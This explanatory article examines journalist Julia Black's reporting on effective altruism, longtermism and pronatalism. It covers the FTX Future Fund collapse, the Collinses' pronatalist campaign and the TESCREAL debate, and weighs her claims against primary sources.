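# Julia Black's reporting on effective altruism and the AI safety community

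## Who Julia Black is and what she has written on the subject

Julia Black is an American features writer who covers the technology industry and its role in politics and society. In November 2022, days after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, Insider (now Business Insider) published her long article on pronatalism among wealthy people in technology. Pronatalism is the view that falling birth rates are a serious problem and that people should have more children. Effective altruism (EA) came up in that article and again in a podcast interview she gave in May 2023. EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. By 2022, one of its main concerns was AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction.

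Black came to effective altruism and AI safety through the beliefs of rich people she was already reporting on. None of the articles listed below is mainly about effective altruism, so readers have to piece together her account of the movement from her articles on other subjects.

### Career

Black worked at Bon Appétit, Esquire and Vox Media before joining Insider, according to her staff biography at The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business. At Insider she was a senior correspondent who wrote long features and investigations. In 2023 she moved to The Information's Weekend section, a weekly magazine whose stated purpose is to chronicle "the powers, players and cultural forces" of Silicon Valley.

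By July 2025 she was working independently. That month Omidyar Network (2025), the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, named her one of six Reporters in Residence. The six-month residency is for freelance journalists. Under the terms in Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program*, reporters receive a monthly stipend, travel expenses and access to the organisation's staff, and keep full editorial control. The short biography on Omidyar Network's *Julia Black* page lists the trends she has covered as pronatalism, Christianity in tech, the industry's swing to the right and advanced reproductive technologies, and the list does not include effective altruism or AI safety.

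Black came to the subject through a tip about Elon Musk's children. She said on *Pronatalism and Silicon Valley's Right-Wing Turn*, an episode of Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast critical of the technology industry, that a source in Austin told her around the spring of 2022 that Musk had more children than the public knew, and that this was part of a worldview. She almost didn't pursue the tip, but it led her to the twins Musk had with Shivon Zilis, an executive at his brain-implant company Neuralink, then to other people who shared his worries about population, and through them to the ideas about the far future that many of them also held.

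### The relevant pieces

- 17 November 2022, Insider: the pronatalism feature, "Billionaires like Elon Musk want to save civilization...", which the Center for Genetics and Society's *Hipster Eugenics* credits with tying effective altruism and concern for the far future to the wish for genetically superior children.
- 3 April 2023, Insider: Black (2023), in *Peace, love, and Hitler*, profiled Lex Fridman, an AI researcher whose podcast welcomes controversial guests. The link to effective altruism is thin, and lies mostly in the tech elite around the show.
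- Spring 2023, Insider: a profile of Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.
- May 2023: the Tech Won't Save Us interview, where she talks about effective altruism directly and at some length.
- Around the second half of 2023, The Information: an interview with Cristóbal Valenzuela, head of the AI video company Runway, who "Tries to Dampen the Doomerism", meaning the expectation that AI will end in catastrophe.
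- Late November 2023, The Information: "From King to Exile to King Again", with Paris Martineau, on the week in which OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back.
- Around mid-2024, The Information: "Dawn of the Silicon Valley Superbaby", with Margaux MacColl, which returns to the reproductive side of the 2022 feature.

The podcast transcript is free to read in full, and an archived copy of the 2022 feature is also available. The Information shows non-subscribers little more than an article's headline and byline, from which readers can tell that Black covered a subject but not what she found. The same is true of her later headlines on related subjects, such as "How the Media Missed the Rise of the New Tech Right" and "The Antichrist and the New Apostles".

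Other journalists wrote two well-known pieces from the period. Lakshmi Varanasi wrote Insider's January 2023 retrospective on effective altruism, and Ellen Huet wrote Bloomberg Businessweek's report on the Bay Area scene around it.

### Her method

When Paris Marx, host of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, asked Black what she was trying to understand, she said she was interested in "the conversations that are happening behind closed doors" among very wealthy and powerful people, why they would rather the public didn't hear them, and how those conversations affect everyone else. She called herself "a pretty traditional reporter", in the sense that she talks to a lot of people, puts the facts on paper and lets readers decide. She also thinks it is "ridiculous" to pretend that reporters have no values. She argued that if Musk can project his values onto his companies, the rest of the population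 may ask about theirs.

These two descriptions are slightly at odds, but both fit what she goes on to say. She describes doing traditional reporting, such as putting Musk's father on the record about his son's duty to spread his "superior DNA" and asking geneticists whether the technologies the pronatalists rely on work (she reports that there is a lot of debate). She asks her subjects to explain themselves openly. But she also speaks of "fascist-leaning ideologies" and says that these people's habit of reducing life to data is what most fascinates and most alienates her.

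It matters whether a claim comes from an article or from the interview, because a conversation with a sympathetic host has no editor or fact-checker. When Black says that some rationalist types she has talked to "fundamentally don't believe that love exists", she doesn't name them or say how many there are, so the remark is hard to use as evidence about anyone in particular. The named, on-the-record quotations are easier to use as evidence about the people quoted.

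Black's early admirers were mostly people who already distrusted her subjects. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and a leading critic of the movements around AI, responded to the Fridman profile by calling Black "one of the few on to these people". The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against genetically engineered babies, called the pronatalism feature well researched. Such praise is weak evidence that her reporting is accurate, but it doesn't suggest that she got anything wrong.

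### Effective altruism and its neighbours

Outsiders often confuse several things that Black's subjects would separate, the broadest of which is effective altruism. Its basic question is which use of a given amount of money, or of a working life, would help others most. In *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, a report for Fortune, Kahn (2022) names the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord as co-founders and writes that members promise to donate all the money they can spare. That overstates what most members promise, since the movement's best-known pledge is for a tenth of income. But some did follow a doctrine called "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job to have more to donate.

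Longtermism is a moral view, which an effective altruist may or may not hold. It says that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Much of its force comes from arithmetic. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. Then an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, a million future lives:

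10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶

Few ordinary charities can match that, so longtermists give great weight to existential risks, which could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Kahn lists the usual candidates: pathogens that don't yet exist, nuclear war, asteroids and powerful AI. The argument's obvious weakness is the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody has a good way to measure. The conclusion changes with that figure, and even reverses if the action might raise the risk instead.

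On the podcast, Black said that longtermism is also about saving "future simulated lives" on microchips in space. Some longtermists do count digital minds among the future beings who matter, but the definition doesn't require it.

"Rationalism" is more confusing because the word has two uses. It is the name of a community of people, online and in the Bay Area, who try to reason better and who took up the danger from AI before most academics or companies did. This use is unrelated to the philosophical doctrine of the same name. Black uses the word more loosely, for an attitude that strips decisions of "emotion and fairness" for the sake of optimisation. Many people in technology may have that attitude without ever having met a member of the community, and a member could reject it.

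AI safety is a field of work that people enter for many reasons, of which longtermism is only one. A researcher who thinks dangerous systems could arrive within a couple of decades can worry about them for the sake of people alive today, without holding any theory about the trillions who might live in the future. An objection to longtermism therefore doesn't automatically count against AI safety. Similarly, an effective altruist who pays for malaria nets may have no interest in AI.

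Although the ideas are fairly easy to distinguish, the people and the money overlapped much more. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, describes how effective altruism arrived from Britain and found its most loyal audience in Silicon Valley, and counts many of OpenAI's safety staff among its early adherents. One person could easily belong to rationalist social circles, believe in effective altruism and work as an AI safety researcher with a grant from a longtermist fund, which in 2022 was quite likely to be Sam Bankman-Fried's.

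### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and Alameda Research, a trading firm. He was the most famous example of earning to give, and he told journalists that he had gone into finance only because of that doctrine. He promised to give away his entire fortune, which Kahn says was more than $22 billion at one point.

He gave to longtermist causes mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had awarded $160 million, some of it to the movement's own institutions. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that promotes the movement worldwide, received $13.9 million. Longview, which makes its own grants on nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist causes, received $15 million. Kahn points out that Longview's listed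 advisers included MacAskill, who also advised the Future Fund, and Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive.

By the middle of 2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and 119 of them were for less than $50,000. It gave more than a hundred people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to hand out on its behalf, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Artificial intelligence accounted for 76 of the 262, more than any other cause, but received only about $20 million, or 15 per cent of the money. Work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophe received about $30 million, and effective altruism itself about $34 million. Because so many of the grants were small, the failure of one company affected individual researchers and students as well as institutions.

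In early November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the company could not pay them. Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November. Kahn puts it on the Friday, but Reynolds's story was already out early that morning. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they were leaving because they could no longer do their work or process grants, and because they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had funded it. They expected that the fund would fail to honour many grants it had promised. MacAskill was one of the five who signed. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

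People inside the movement immediately began arguing over who was to blame. MacAskill wrote that anyone at FTX who had committed fraud had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", and he cited passages in which he and Ord had warned readers against doing harm for the sake of a greater good. Kahn noticed that part of the case in those passages was itself a calculation that the bad publicity would hurt the cause more than the harm would help it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the movement's largest donors, wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or supplied a "convenient rationalization" for it, and he thought both were bad.

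A former Alameda employee who had left after a dispute in 2018 gave a third view in the comments beneath the statement by Beckstead and colleagues. The commenter wrote that Bankman-Fried had always disregarded legal safeguards and tended to think that ends justify means, but had not learned this from effective altruism. The commenter added that he had seemed more interested in power than in doing good, but asked readers to put hardly any weight on that judgement. That seems fair, since it came from someone who had clashed badly with him. But the complaint about safeguards dated from four years before the collapse, and other commenters asked why it had not reached more of the people who were taking his money.

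## Effective altruism and pronatalism in the November 2022 feature

Black's Insider feature follows Malcolm and Simone Collins, a married couple then aged 36 and 35 with three small children, who had founded the nonprofit Pronatalist.org. Effective altruism and longtermism come up in only a few passages. In these, Black writes that the Collinses see pronatalism as a natural extension of ideas already popular in technology hubs such as Austin. She names longtermism, effective altruism and transhumanism, which aims to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits.

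The couple's plan relies on compound growth. If they have eight children, and every descendant also has eight, the eleventh generation alone would number

8¹¹ ≈ 8.59 billion

which is more than the world's population in November 2022. The Center for Genetics and Society accepted the arithmetic but called the assumptions "completely cuckoo", since every descendant would have to go along with the plan and none could have children with even a distant cousin. One effective altruist who read the feature took the 11 generations for a joke. It probably wasn't one, because the couple had used the same sum in a post of their own five months earlier and added that their family intended to do it.

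They had also started choosing among their embryos, without editing any genes. A company called Genomic Prediction scored the embryos before the birth of their third child, Titan Invictus. Such scores estimate the risk of particular diseases by adding up the small effects of many gene variants. On a scale where zero is average and higher is better, the embryo they chose scored 1.9 and one they rejected scored −0.96. They disregarded the risk score for autism, which Simone has.

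Black places the Collinses among much richer people. In February 2022 Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal and a close ally of Elon Musk, hosted a gathering at his home on Lake Travis in Austin to discuss "The End of Western Civilization". One anonymous source who had worked closely with Musk for several years told Black that Musk was serious about the idea that wealth is linked to IQ, and that he urged "all the rich men he knew" to have as many children as possible. Musk had also tweeted about *Idiocracy*, a film in which intelligent people stop having children and the unintelligent populate the earth.

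The passage that most alarmed effective altruists was a text message Simone Collins sent on 12 November, the day after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Collinses had never been directly associated with Bankman-Fried, and they saw an opportunity. She wrote that their faction, which she described as more conservative, pronatalist and likely to fund itself, was now "100X more likely to become a real, dominant faction" in effective altruism.

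### The argument behind the feature

Put in order, Black's passages on longtermism amount to this argument:

1. Longtermists fear that technological progress will stall, because a stagnant civilisation is more likely to collapse or die out.
2. Falling birth rates will make progress stall, because fewer people means fewer researchers.
3. Some people would make up the shortfall by having more children of a particular kind, whom they expect to be genetically superior.
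4. These people have money and ties to effective altruism, so they could turn the movement to their own ends.

Black reports that longtermists fear stagnation and blame falling birth rates for it. Her evidence is a chapter on the subject in William MacAskill's best-selling book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), and the chapter supports her. MacAskill doubts that the world can keep quadrupling its research effort and concludes that stagnation is likely unless a breakthrough technology or a new population boom arrives in time. He is only one longtermist, though probably the best known.

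The Collinses' own worry about population is more economic. They made their case in "New Cause Area: Demographic Collapse", posted on 30 June 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Their example was South Korea, where they expected the birth rate to fall to 0.7 children per woman. Half of any population is male, so each generation would be about 0.35 times the size of the last, and 100 Koreans would have 35 children, 12 grandchildren and 4 great-grandchildren. Cities would have financial trouble early because they have fixed debts. If a city spends half its revenue on pensions and debt, and its tax base shrinks by 30 per cent, the money left for everything else falls by 60 per cent.

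The example of the city is the best part of the Collinses' case, and their claim about the whole economy is weaker. They assume that output per worker grows linearly while population shrinks exponentially, which guarantees that the economy eventually contracts. One reader asked whether that was empirically correct, which is a good question, since economists usually treat productivity growth as compounding too. Other readers thought AI would make up for the missing workers long before the shortage became serious. The Collinses replied that "AI can fix it" could be said of almost any problem.

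Black's evidence for selective reproduction is much stronger, because named people describe what they have done. The Collinses' post gives a motive rather different from Musk's. They wrote that, based on their survey data, they expected an "ISIS-ocracy" rather than an *Idiocracy*. They argued that people drawn to altruistic and egalitarian ideas have few children, and that if this openness is partly inherited, evolution will remove it from the population. They guessed that effective altruists have about 0.7 children per woman, but acknowledged that this was an anecdotal impression.

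Malcolm Collins calls himself "a long-time EA" on his forum profile, though he adds that he had only recently begun to post there. Black has more substantial evidence of Musk's ties to the movement. Text messages released in September 2022, during Musk's legal battle with Twitter, showed MacAskill offering to introduce him to Bankman-Fried, who then considered joining Musk's bid for the company but backed away. Musk and MacAskill had met at a conference in 2015, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, and in August 2022 Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy".

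Musk, one of the world's most prominent pronatalists, knew MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders. But the introduction concerned the purchase of Twitter, so it is weak evidence that MacAskill shared Musk's views about children. Black writes that MacAskill had never explicitly endorsed pronatalism and that he declined to be interviewed. She also places him at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and calls Musk a major donor to the institute. Both details are unconfirmed, but the argument doesn't depend on either.

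Black goes further in a short companion article, *'Pronatalism' explained*, where she writes that some pronatalist thinking "traces back to" longtermism. As support, she cites a remark by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a comment from Émile Torres, a former longtermist who now campaigns against the movement. That isn't enough to show that the thinking came from longtermism. Pronatalism is centuries older, and two groups can share a worry without one having learned it from the other.

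### What MacAskill and Bostrom wrote

Black reports that one solution MacAskill offered was cloning or genetically optimising "a small subset of the population" to have "Einstein-level research abilities", which would "compensate for having fewer people overall". The words she quotes are in chapter 7 of the book. He does present cloned scientists, or people engineered to be better researchers, as a possible way to restart growth.

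He then gives reasons to doubt that it will happen. The technology may not be feasible, and regulators and strong social norms would stand in the way, especially of the radical versions that would make the most difference. He writes that human cloning is already within reach and that the world has decided against it, "which may well be for the best". He worries that cloning could make it easier for bad values to become permanently entrenched.

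MacAskill was surveying ways out of stagnation and had doubts about cloning, but because the feature leaves this out, a reader would think he was recommending it. His reservation is fairly mild, though, and applies more to cloning than to genetic engineering. One effective altruist, shocked by Black's version, read the full passage and found it less awful, but still bad enough to "think twice about associating with MacAskill".

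Black was not alone in reading the book as pronatalist. *Effective Altruists Need Not Be Pronatalist Longtermists* (2024), a philosophy paper, interprets MacAskill as arguing that people should ensure a very well-populated future, on the assumption that the future will be more good than bad. The paper rejects that argument because it leaves out moral considerations most people accept. But a longtermist could want a large population over the coming millennia and still find it silly to want rich people to have more children now.

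Black's treatment of Bostrom is less fair. She writes that he feared "advanced civilized society" might collapse if "intellectually talented individuals" had too few children. Both phrases come from one sentence in his paper *Existential Risks* (2002). In that sentence, he suggests that such a society may depend on having enough talented people, without mentioning fertility. He then notes that intellectual achievement and fertility seem to be negatively correlated in some places, and that if this continued for a very long time, humans might evolve to be "less brainy but more fertile".

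Bostrom's next sentences make this much less alarming. He wrote that IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, though he thought it unsettled whether that reflected real gains. He expected that parents would soon be able to choose genes that correlate with intelligence and health, and that natural evolution was so slow that other developments would make the issue irrelevant first. He listed the scenario as one possible cause of a "crunch", in which humanity survives but never regains or exceeds its present level of technology. He thought crunches were much less likely than sudden disasters and should not dominate anyone's thinking.

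Bostrom therefore described a possibility that he went on to discount. But his point about parents choosing genes helps Black's larger case, since it treats genetic selection as a reason not to worry. His heading, "'Dysgenic' pressures", also borrows the vocabulary of eugenics, even inside quotation marks. His remark that evolution is slow is a strong objection to the Collinses' argument, because if altruistic traits take many generations to die out, much else will change first.

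### Where the movement's money went in 2022

Black writes that effective altruism is "currently focused on" stopping AI from killing everyone, but the movement's spending doesn't fit that description. About 54 per cent of its funding in 2022 went to global health and about 5 per cent to animal welfare, according to public grant records and an estimate for the rest of the year. The remaining two-fifths or so covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, every other longtermist cause and the movement's own organisations, so AI received less than global health.

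AI's exact share is hard to work out. The FTX Future Fund's 15 per cent is only one funder's figure. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grant-maker, labelled some AI grants simply as "longtermism", including one worth more than $13 million, so a count based on the labels is too low.

Funding is only one measure of a movement's priorities, and Black had noticed a real change. It would have been fair in 2022 to describe effective altruism as "increasingly concerned with AI". Global health had received nearly all of the money in 2012, and by 2022 many members felt that discussion had shifted towards the far future even faster than the grants had. The trend continued. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) includes a rough breakdown in which AI spending grew while spending on other catastrophic risks stayed about level.

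### How effective altruists answered

A user of the Effective Altruism Forum posted long extracts from the feature soon after it came out and warned of a possible "opportunistic power grab". The user had a low opinion of the article but thought members should know about Simone Collins's text message. When a commenter doubted the Collinses would succeed, the user replied that any plan to co-opt the movement was "not going to be obvious". It might look like grants for fertility technology, "population collapse" proposed as a new cause, and familiar phrases about future generations used to justify both. The user conceded that this was "a little conspiratorial" and hard to falsify.

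The sharpest criticism of Black came from a commenter who called the article "not very well-reported" and complained that it moved between people without making clear how they were connected or how much they had influenced one another. This seems right about the links to effective altruism, for the reasons given above. The same commenter did not judge the Collinses because Black had paraphrased several of their most damaging claims. The couple's own post confirms at least her paraphrase of the plan for 11 generations. The commenter admitted some concern about the text message, but thought the Collinses "hilariously wrong" about their chances of taking over.

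Others objected to the warning itself. One commenter did not want it to become politically unacceptable within the movement to explore questions that pronatalists raise, or to find their arguments compelling. The original poster answered that if flat-earthers announced that they hoped to become a dominant faction, nobody would need to refute them before raising the alarm. The reply was that everyone in the discussion already agreed about the shape of the earth, whereas pronatalism covers many views, some of them harmless. One self-described pronatalist and longtermist in the thread said they did not fear that falling birth rates would bring down civilisation.

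The two sides were partly arguing about different things. A person could believe both that population decline deserves study and that a group hoping to dominate a charity movement deserves watching. It is less clear whether the Collinses were such a group. In her message, Simone predicted and welcomed influence but did not set out a plan to gain it.

Most of the effective altruists who voted on the couple's ideas had already rejected them. *Population decline*, a forum page that collects posts on the subject, lists their June 2022 post at minus 31 points and a post on fertility from the previous month at plus 52. That suggests readers objected to the Collinses' version more than to the topic. On her forum page, *Simone H Collins*, she answers charges of genetic determinism, homophobia and ethnonationalism. She writes that traits are heritable, that humanity benefits from their diversity,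 and that a hard demographic collapse would probably produce a society hostile to gay rights. She also worries that the movement is becoming too concerned with "performative progressivism".

Later discussions raised objections closer to the movement's own concerns. One argument in *Is there a case for pronatalism as an effective cause area* (2023), also on the forum, was that most people think it is better to save an existing person than to create a new one, even if they value large populations in theory. If so, raising birth rates would have to be justified by its effect on catastrophic risk. A regular listener to the Collinses' podcast, who had been strongly pronatalist, began to turn against the cause because each additional person would probably eat meat and so add to the suffering of farmed animals.

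The most concrete link between the Collinses and the movement's donors was a grant that forum users pointed out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists the grant as $482,000 for the general support of Pronatalist.org from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype whom the fund advises. It was the sixth-largest of 28 recommendations and about 5 per cent of the roughly $9.5 million total. Other recipients included the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, and Longview.

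The fund warns that some listed grants might not go through, but Fortune (2024) later reported that Tallinn had donated just under half a million dollars to the couple's foundation. The donation is good evidence that one important funder of AI safety, or at least someone advising him, thought the Collinses worth supporting, but not of what effective altruists in general believed. The fund favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about, and says its list doesn't represent the advisers' average opinion.

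Black's feature got a warmer reception outside the movement. The Center for Genetics and Society praised it, as did Fyodor Urnov, a genome-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who called it superb reporting. He expected the movement to turn next to editing embryos for "enhancement" and wanted a ban. Urnov's expertise qualifies him to judge the article's genetics, but not its account of effective altruism.

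### Where pronatalism found its allies

Simone Collins's prediction did not come true. Pronatalism gained a great deal of influence after 2022, but mostly on the American right.

The change was visible by December 2023, when the couple were featured speakers at the first Natal Conference in Austin. Center for Genetics and Society's *Natalism and Hipster Eugenics*, written before the event, cites a Guardian report that the conference's organiser, Kevin Dolan, had promoted it on far-right podcasts and explicitly linked it to eugenics. A reporter for The Drift found about a hundred people there, listening to wealthy technology entrepreneurs alongside Christian nationalists. Some speakers had little interest in persuading reluctant people to have children and wanted to build "high fertility subcultures" that would outgrow everyone else. Malcolm Collins had described a similar aim to Black.

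Musk also committed $10 million to a population research group at the University of Texas at Austin. Its director, Dean Spears, has called for a "compassionate, factual and fair conversation" about depopulation, and his tone is very different from that of the conference's promoters. Malcolm Collins called Musk the movement's "king" and told the Guardian that having the world's richest and most powerful person advocate for a cause "helps a lot".

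By 2025 pronatalism had supporters in government. Prospect reported that JD Vance used his first speech as vice-president to call for "more babies in the United States of America". The Heritage Foundation, the think tank behind the policy programme Project 2025, was also explicitly pronatalist. In February 2025 Donald Trump signed an order meant to make IVF cheaper and easier to get. Interest in genetic selection also lasted. Mother Jones (2026) described technology billionaires backing both genetic optimisation and AI, and traced the appeal of both to transhumanism.

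Effective altruism's spending shows no comparable turn. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that about 50 per cent of the money directed by the movement's fundraising and grant-making groups goes to global health, 30 per cent to reducing global catastrophic risks, 10 per cent to animal welfare and 5 per cent to climate change. Pronatalism is not among the listed causes. The last 5 per cent or so is unknown or hard to classify, so it could include some pronatalist grants, but a dominant faction's grants would be easier to find.

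## Whether these movements share one ideology

On Tech Won't Save Us, Paris Marx asked Black how effective altruism and longtermism connect to pronatalism. Black answered using TESCREAL, an acronym that Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had recently coined for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. She said these ideas have a lot to do with each other, and that rationalism is "the single ideology that kind of encompasses the rest of them".

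Black used "rationalism" loosely, to mean making decisions without regard to emotion or fairness. She argued that people who think this way accept inequality more easily because it seems reasonable to them that a superior person should get more. She also tied the seven ideas to tech's "sharp veer to the right". She argued that hyper-rationalism also explains the hostility to trans people she saw in that world, because its adherents appeal to how biology "works".

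At times Black claimed that these movements shared more than an outlook. She described "a very strategic program" to make people comfortable discussing things they once found unacceptable, such as superior IQ or choosing a child's eye colour. She named nobody who had told her of such a programme, and people can share an outlook without running one. She called part of this her "best theory", and it seems right to treat it as a theory.

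### What Gebru and Torres mean by the bundle

Black borrowed an idea that Gebru and Torres were still developing. Their paper came out in the journal First Monday in 2024, a year after the podcast. Torres explained the origin of the acronym later in 2023, in a public conversation with Gebru that the news site Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Gebru and Torres were writing about influential people in AI, and listing every movement each person belonged to had become unmanageable. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the extropian movement, expected the singularity, worked closely with a leading cosmist, had ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism.

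The less familiar terms in the acronym refer to varieties of transhumanism. Extropianism, a libertarian movement most active in the early 1990s, was the first organised form. Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Modern cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.

Gebru and Torres use the bundle to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. They trace that goal to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to change the population over many generations by influencing who had children. From the 1970s, genetic engineering made it seem possible to change people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two periods, since early eugenicists developed it and later enthusiasts adopted the new technology. *The TESCREAL Bundle*,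 a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that the old prejudices "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, lists what the seven movements are supposed to have in common: a lineage, overlapping communities, a belief in coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and a great deal of influence. The paper also acknowledges that many people working towards AGI don't hold these views.

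Black, Torres and Gebru all accept the grouping, but each sees something different as central to it. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and puts longtermism at the top, while Gebru thinks the movements share the aim of maximising some kind of utility. Gebru does describe rationalism much as Black does, as a wish to "act like robots". But since the three disagree about what is central, the bundle probably isn't a single doctrine.

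### History, people and beliefs

The acronym implies that the movements share a history, that they share members and funders, and that they share beliefs. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

The historical claim has to be supported by documents showing who took ideas from whom. It is well supported for several of the seven movements. *Making AI Inevitable*, a 2025 historical paper, independently traces much current thinking about AGI to singularitarianism. The claim is weakest for effective altruism, which began around 2009 as a project about global poverty. Black adds little evidence for it. She mentioned eugenics at Stanford on the podcast, but had learned about it from an earlier guest. Her feature shows the Collinses using both eugenic methods, large families and embryo selection, but this resemblance doesn't show where they got the idea.

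A researcher would want surveys and grant records to establish how far the movements' members and funders overlap. Black's reporting is most useful here, because she documents who knows whom, as with the messages between MacAskill and Musk. But her sample may exaggerate the overlap, because she reports on rich and well-connected people, who are likely to be involved in several movements at once, while ordinary members may not be.

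Lists of shared funders can also mislead. Jaiswal's list includes both Dustin Moskovitz and Marc Andreessen. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz largely funds, has put $336 million into AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks the fears behind that research are dangerous nonsense.

Shared beliefs are the hardest to establish, because it isn't enough to find one person who holds all seven. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives the best argument that the movements do have beliefs in common. Brennan says a medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice mainly what they agreed on, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers. Similarly, opponents in Silicon Valley's arguments about AI often share the assumptions that human minds aren't unique,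 that the future will soon get very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. *Making AI Inevitable* also finds common commitments beneath open disagreement, above all the belief that AGI is coming soon.

That last belief is poor evidence of an ideology, since people can reach it by watching what AI systems do. The other beliefs are more distinctive. Black gives vivid evidence that a few people, especially Musk, hold them, but none about how common they are.

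### Cases that test the grouping

An effective altruist who pays for malaria nets belongs to one of the movements in the acronym but may reject all the others. Peter Singer, whose philosophy inspired effective altruism, comes close to doing so. The philosopher Alice Crary, a severe critic of the movement, notes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that Singer doubts humanity is at a uniquely important moment and wants attention returned to present suffering. Torres would still object to Singer's defense of killing some disabled newborns, but that objection is unrelated to AGI or space.

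Torres has conceded the general point, writing in an FAQ on the acronym that effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists. That is a large exception, since more than half of the movement's money went to global health in 2022.

Pronatalists with no interest in AI risk are even harder to fit under the acronym. Pronatalism isn't one of its seven ideologies, and a religious conservative who wants large families may well be appalled by embryo selection. Black explained the link better when she compared it to the alliance between Donald Trump and evangelical Christians, who she thought shared no values but found each other useful. That describes a coalition, which doesn't require a common ideology.

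Andreessen's reported use of the label "TESCREAList" is weak evidence that these movements share one ideology. Marx told Black that Andreessen had described himself that way in his Twitter biography, but Black hadn't seen it, and people often adopt a hostile label to annoy whoever invented it. Andreessen also disagrees with many longtermists about AI. He is an accelerationist, meaning he wants AI developed as fast as possible, and he has written that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder" if someone holds the technology back. Many longtermists want governments to slow its development.

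In the Truthdig article *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres calls this a "family dispute". On a map of ideologies five feet wide, Torres would put the two sides an inch apart and both about three feet from AI ethics, the field concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and exploited workers. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023, provides some support for this view. He called himself a "doomer" who was an accelerationist about everything except human-level AI.

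But the dispute over policy is entirely about that exception. Andreessen wants companies to build AGI as fast as they can, while governments may forbid it if the people he calls his enemies prevail. Torres's account describes the two sides' hopes for the distant future reasonably well, but it is a bad guide to what they want legislatures to do soon.

Black's claim about tech's move to the right is also true of some people but not others. Musk and Andreessen both backed Trump in 2024, so she had noticed a real shift early. Effective altruists mostly didn't join them. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM*, by an effective altruist, puts 72 per cent of the movement on the left or centre-left.

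### Simulated lives

Black said that longtermism is about saving simulated lives. She described people uploading their consciousness to microchips that would float through space after an asteroid had destroyed the earth. The definition of longtermism doesn't require any of this.

Black's reference to microchips does have a basis, however. Torres cites an estimate of 10⁵⁸ future people in the accessible universe, and numbers that large depend on counting digital people living in computer simulations. Leading longtermists also expect, or hope, that humanity will change. Toby Ord has written that preserving humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy". Black left out Bostrom's condition that the machines must be conscious. He would consider it a catastrophe if machines without experiences replaced people.

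The case for reducing existential risk works without any digital people. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on earth for another billion years. With lives of a hundred years, that makes

(10⁹ people × 10⁹ years) ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save a hundred million (10⁸) lives in expectation, all of them biological and on earth. Some people who care about the far future oppose a future of digital minds. *Against TESCREALISM* gives the example of Brian Tomasik, who wants above all to prevent extreme suffering and is against both creating digital minds and colonising space.

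Black presented one prominent version of longtermism as the whole view. She also conflated uploading existing people with creating new digital ones, though a longtermist could value either, both or neither.

### Love, emotion and fairness

According to Black, the rationalists who don't believe in love see it as a hormonal delusion that serves reproduction. People may well have told her this, but the rationalist community's best-known texts don't teach it. The community's founder, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued in the essay *Feeling Rational* (2007) that an emotion is irrational only if it rests on mistaken beliefs or bad reasoning. In *Explaining vs. Explaining Away* (2008), he argued that a physical explanation of the rainbow doesn't make the rainbow unreal. By the same reasoning, discovering that hormones cause love wouldn't make it unreal.

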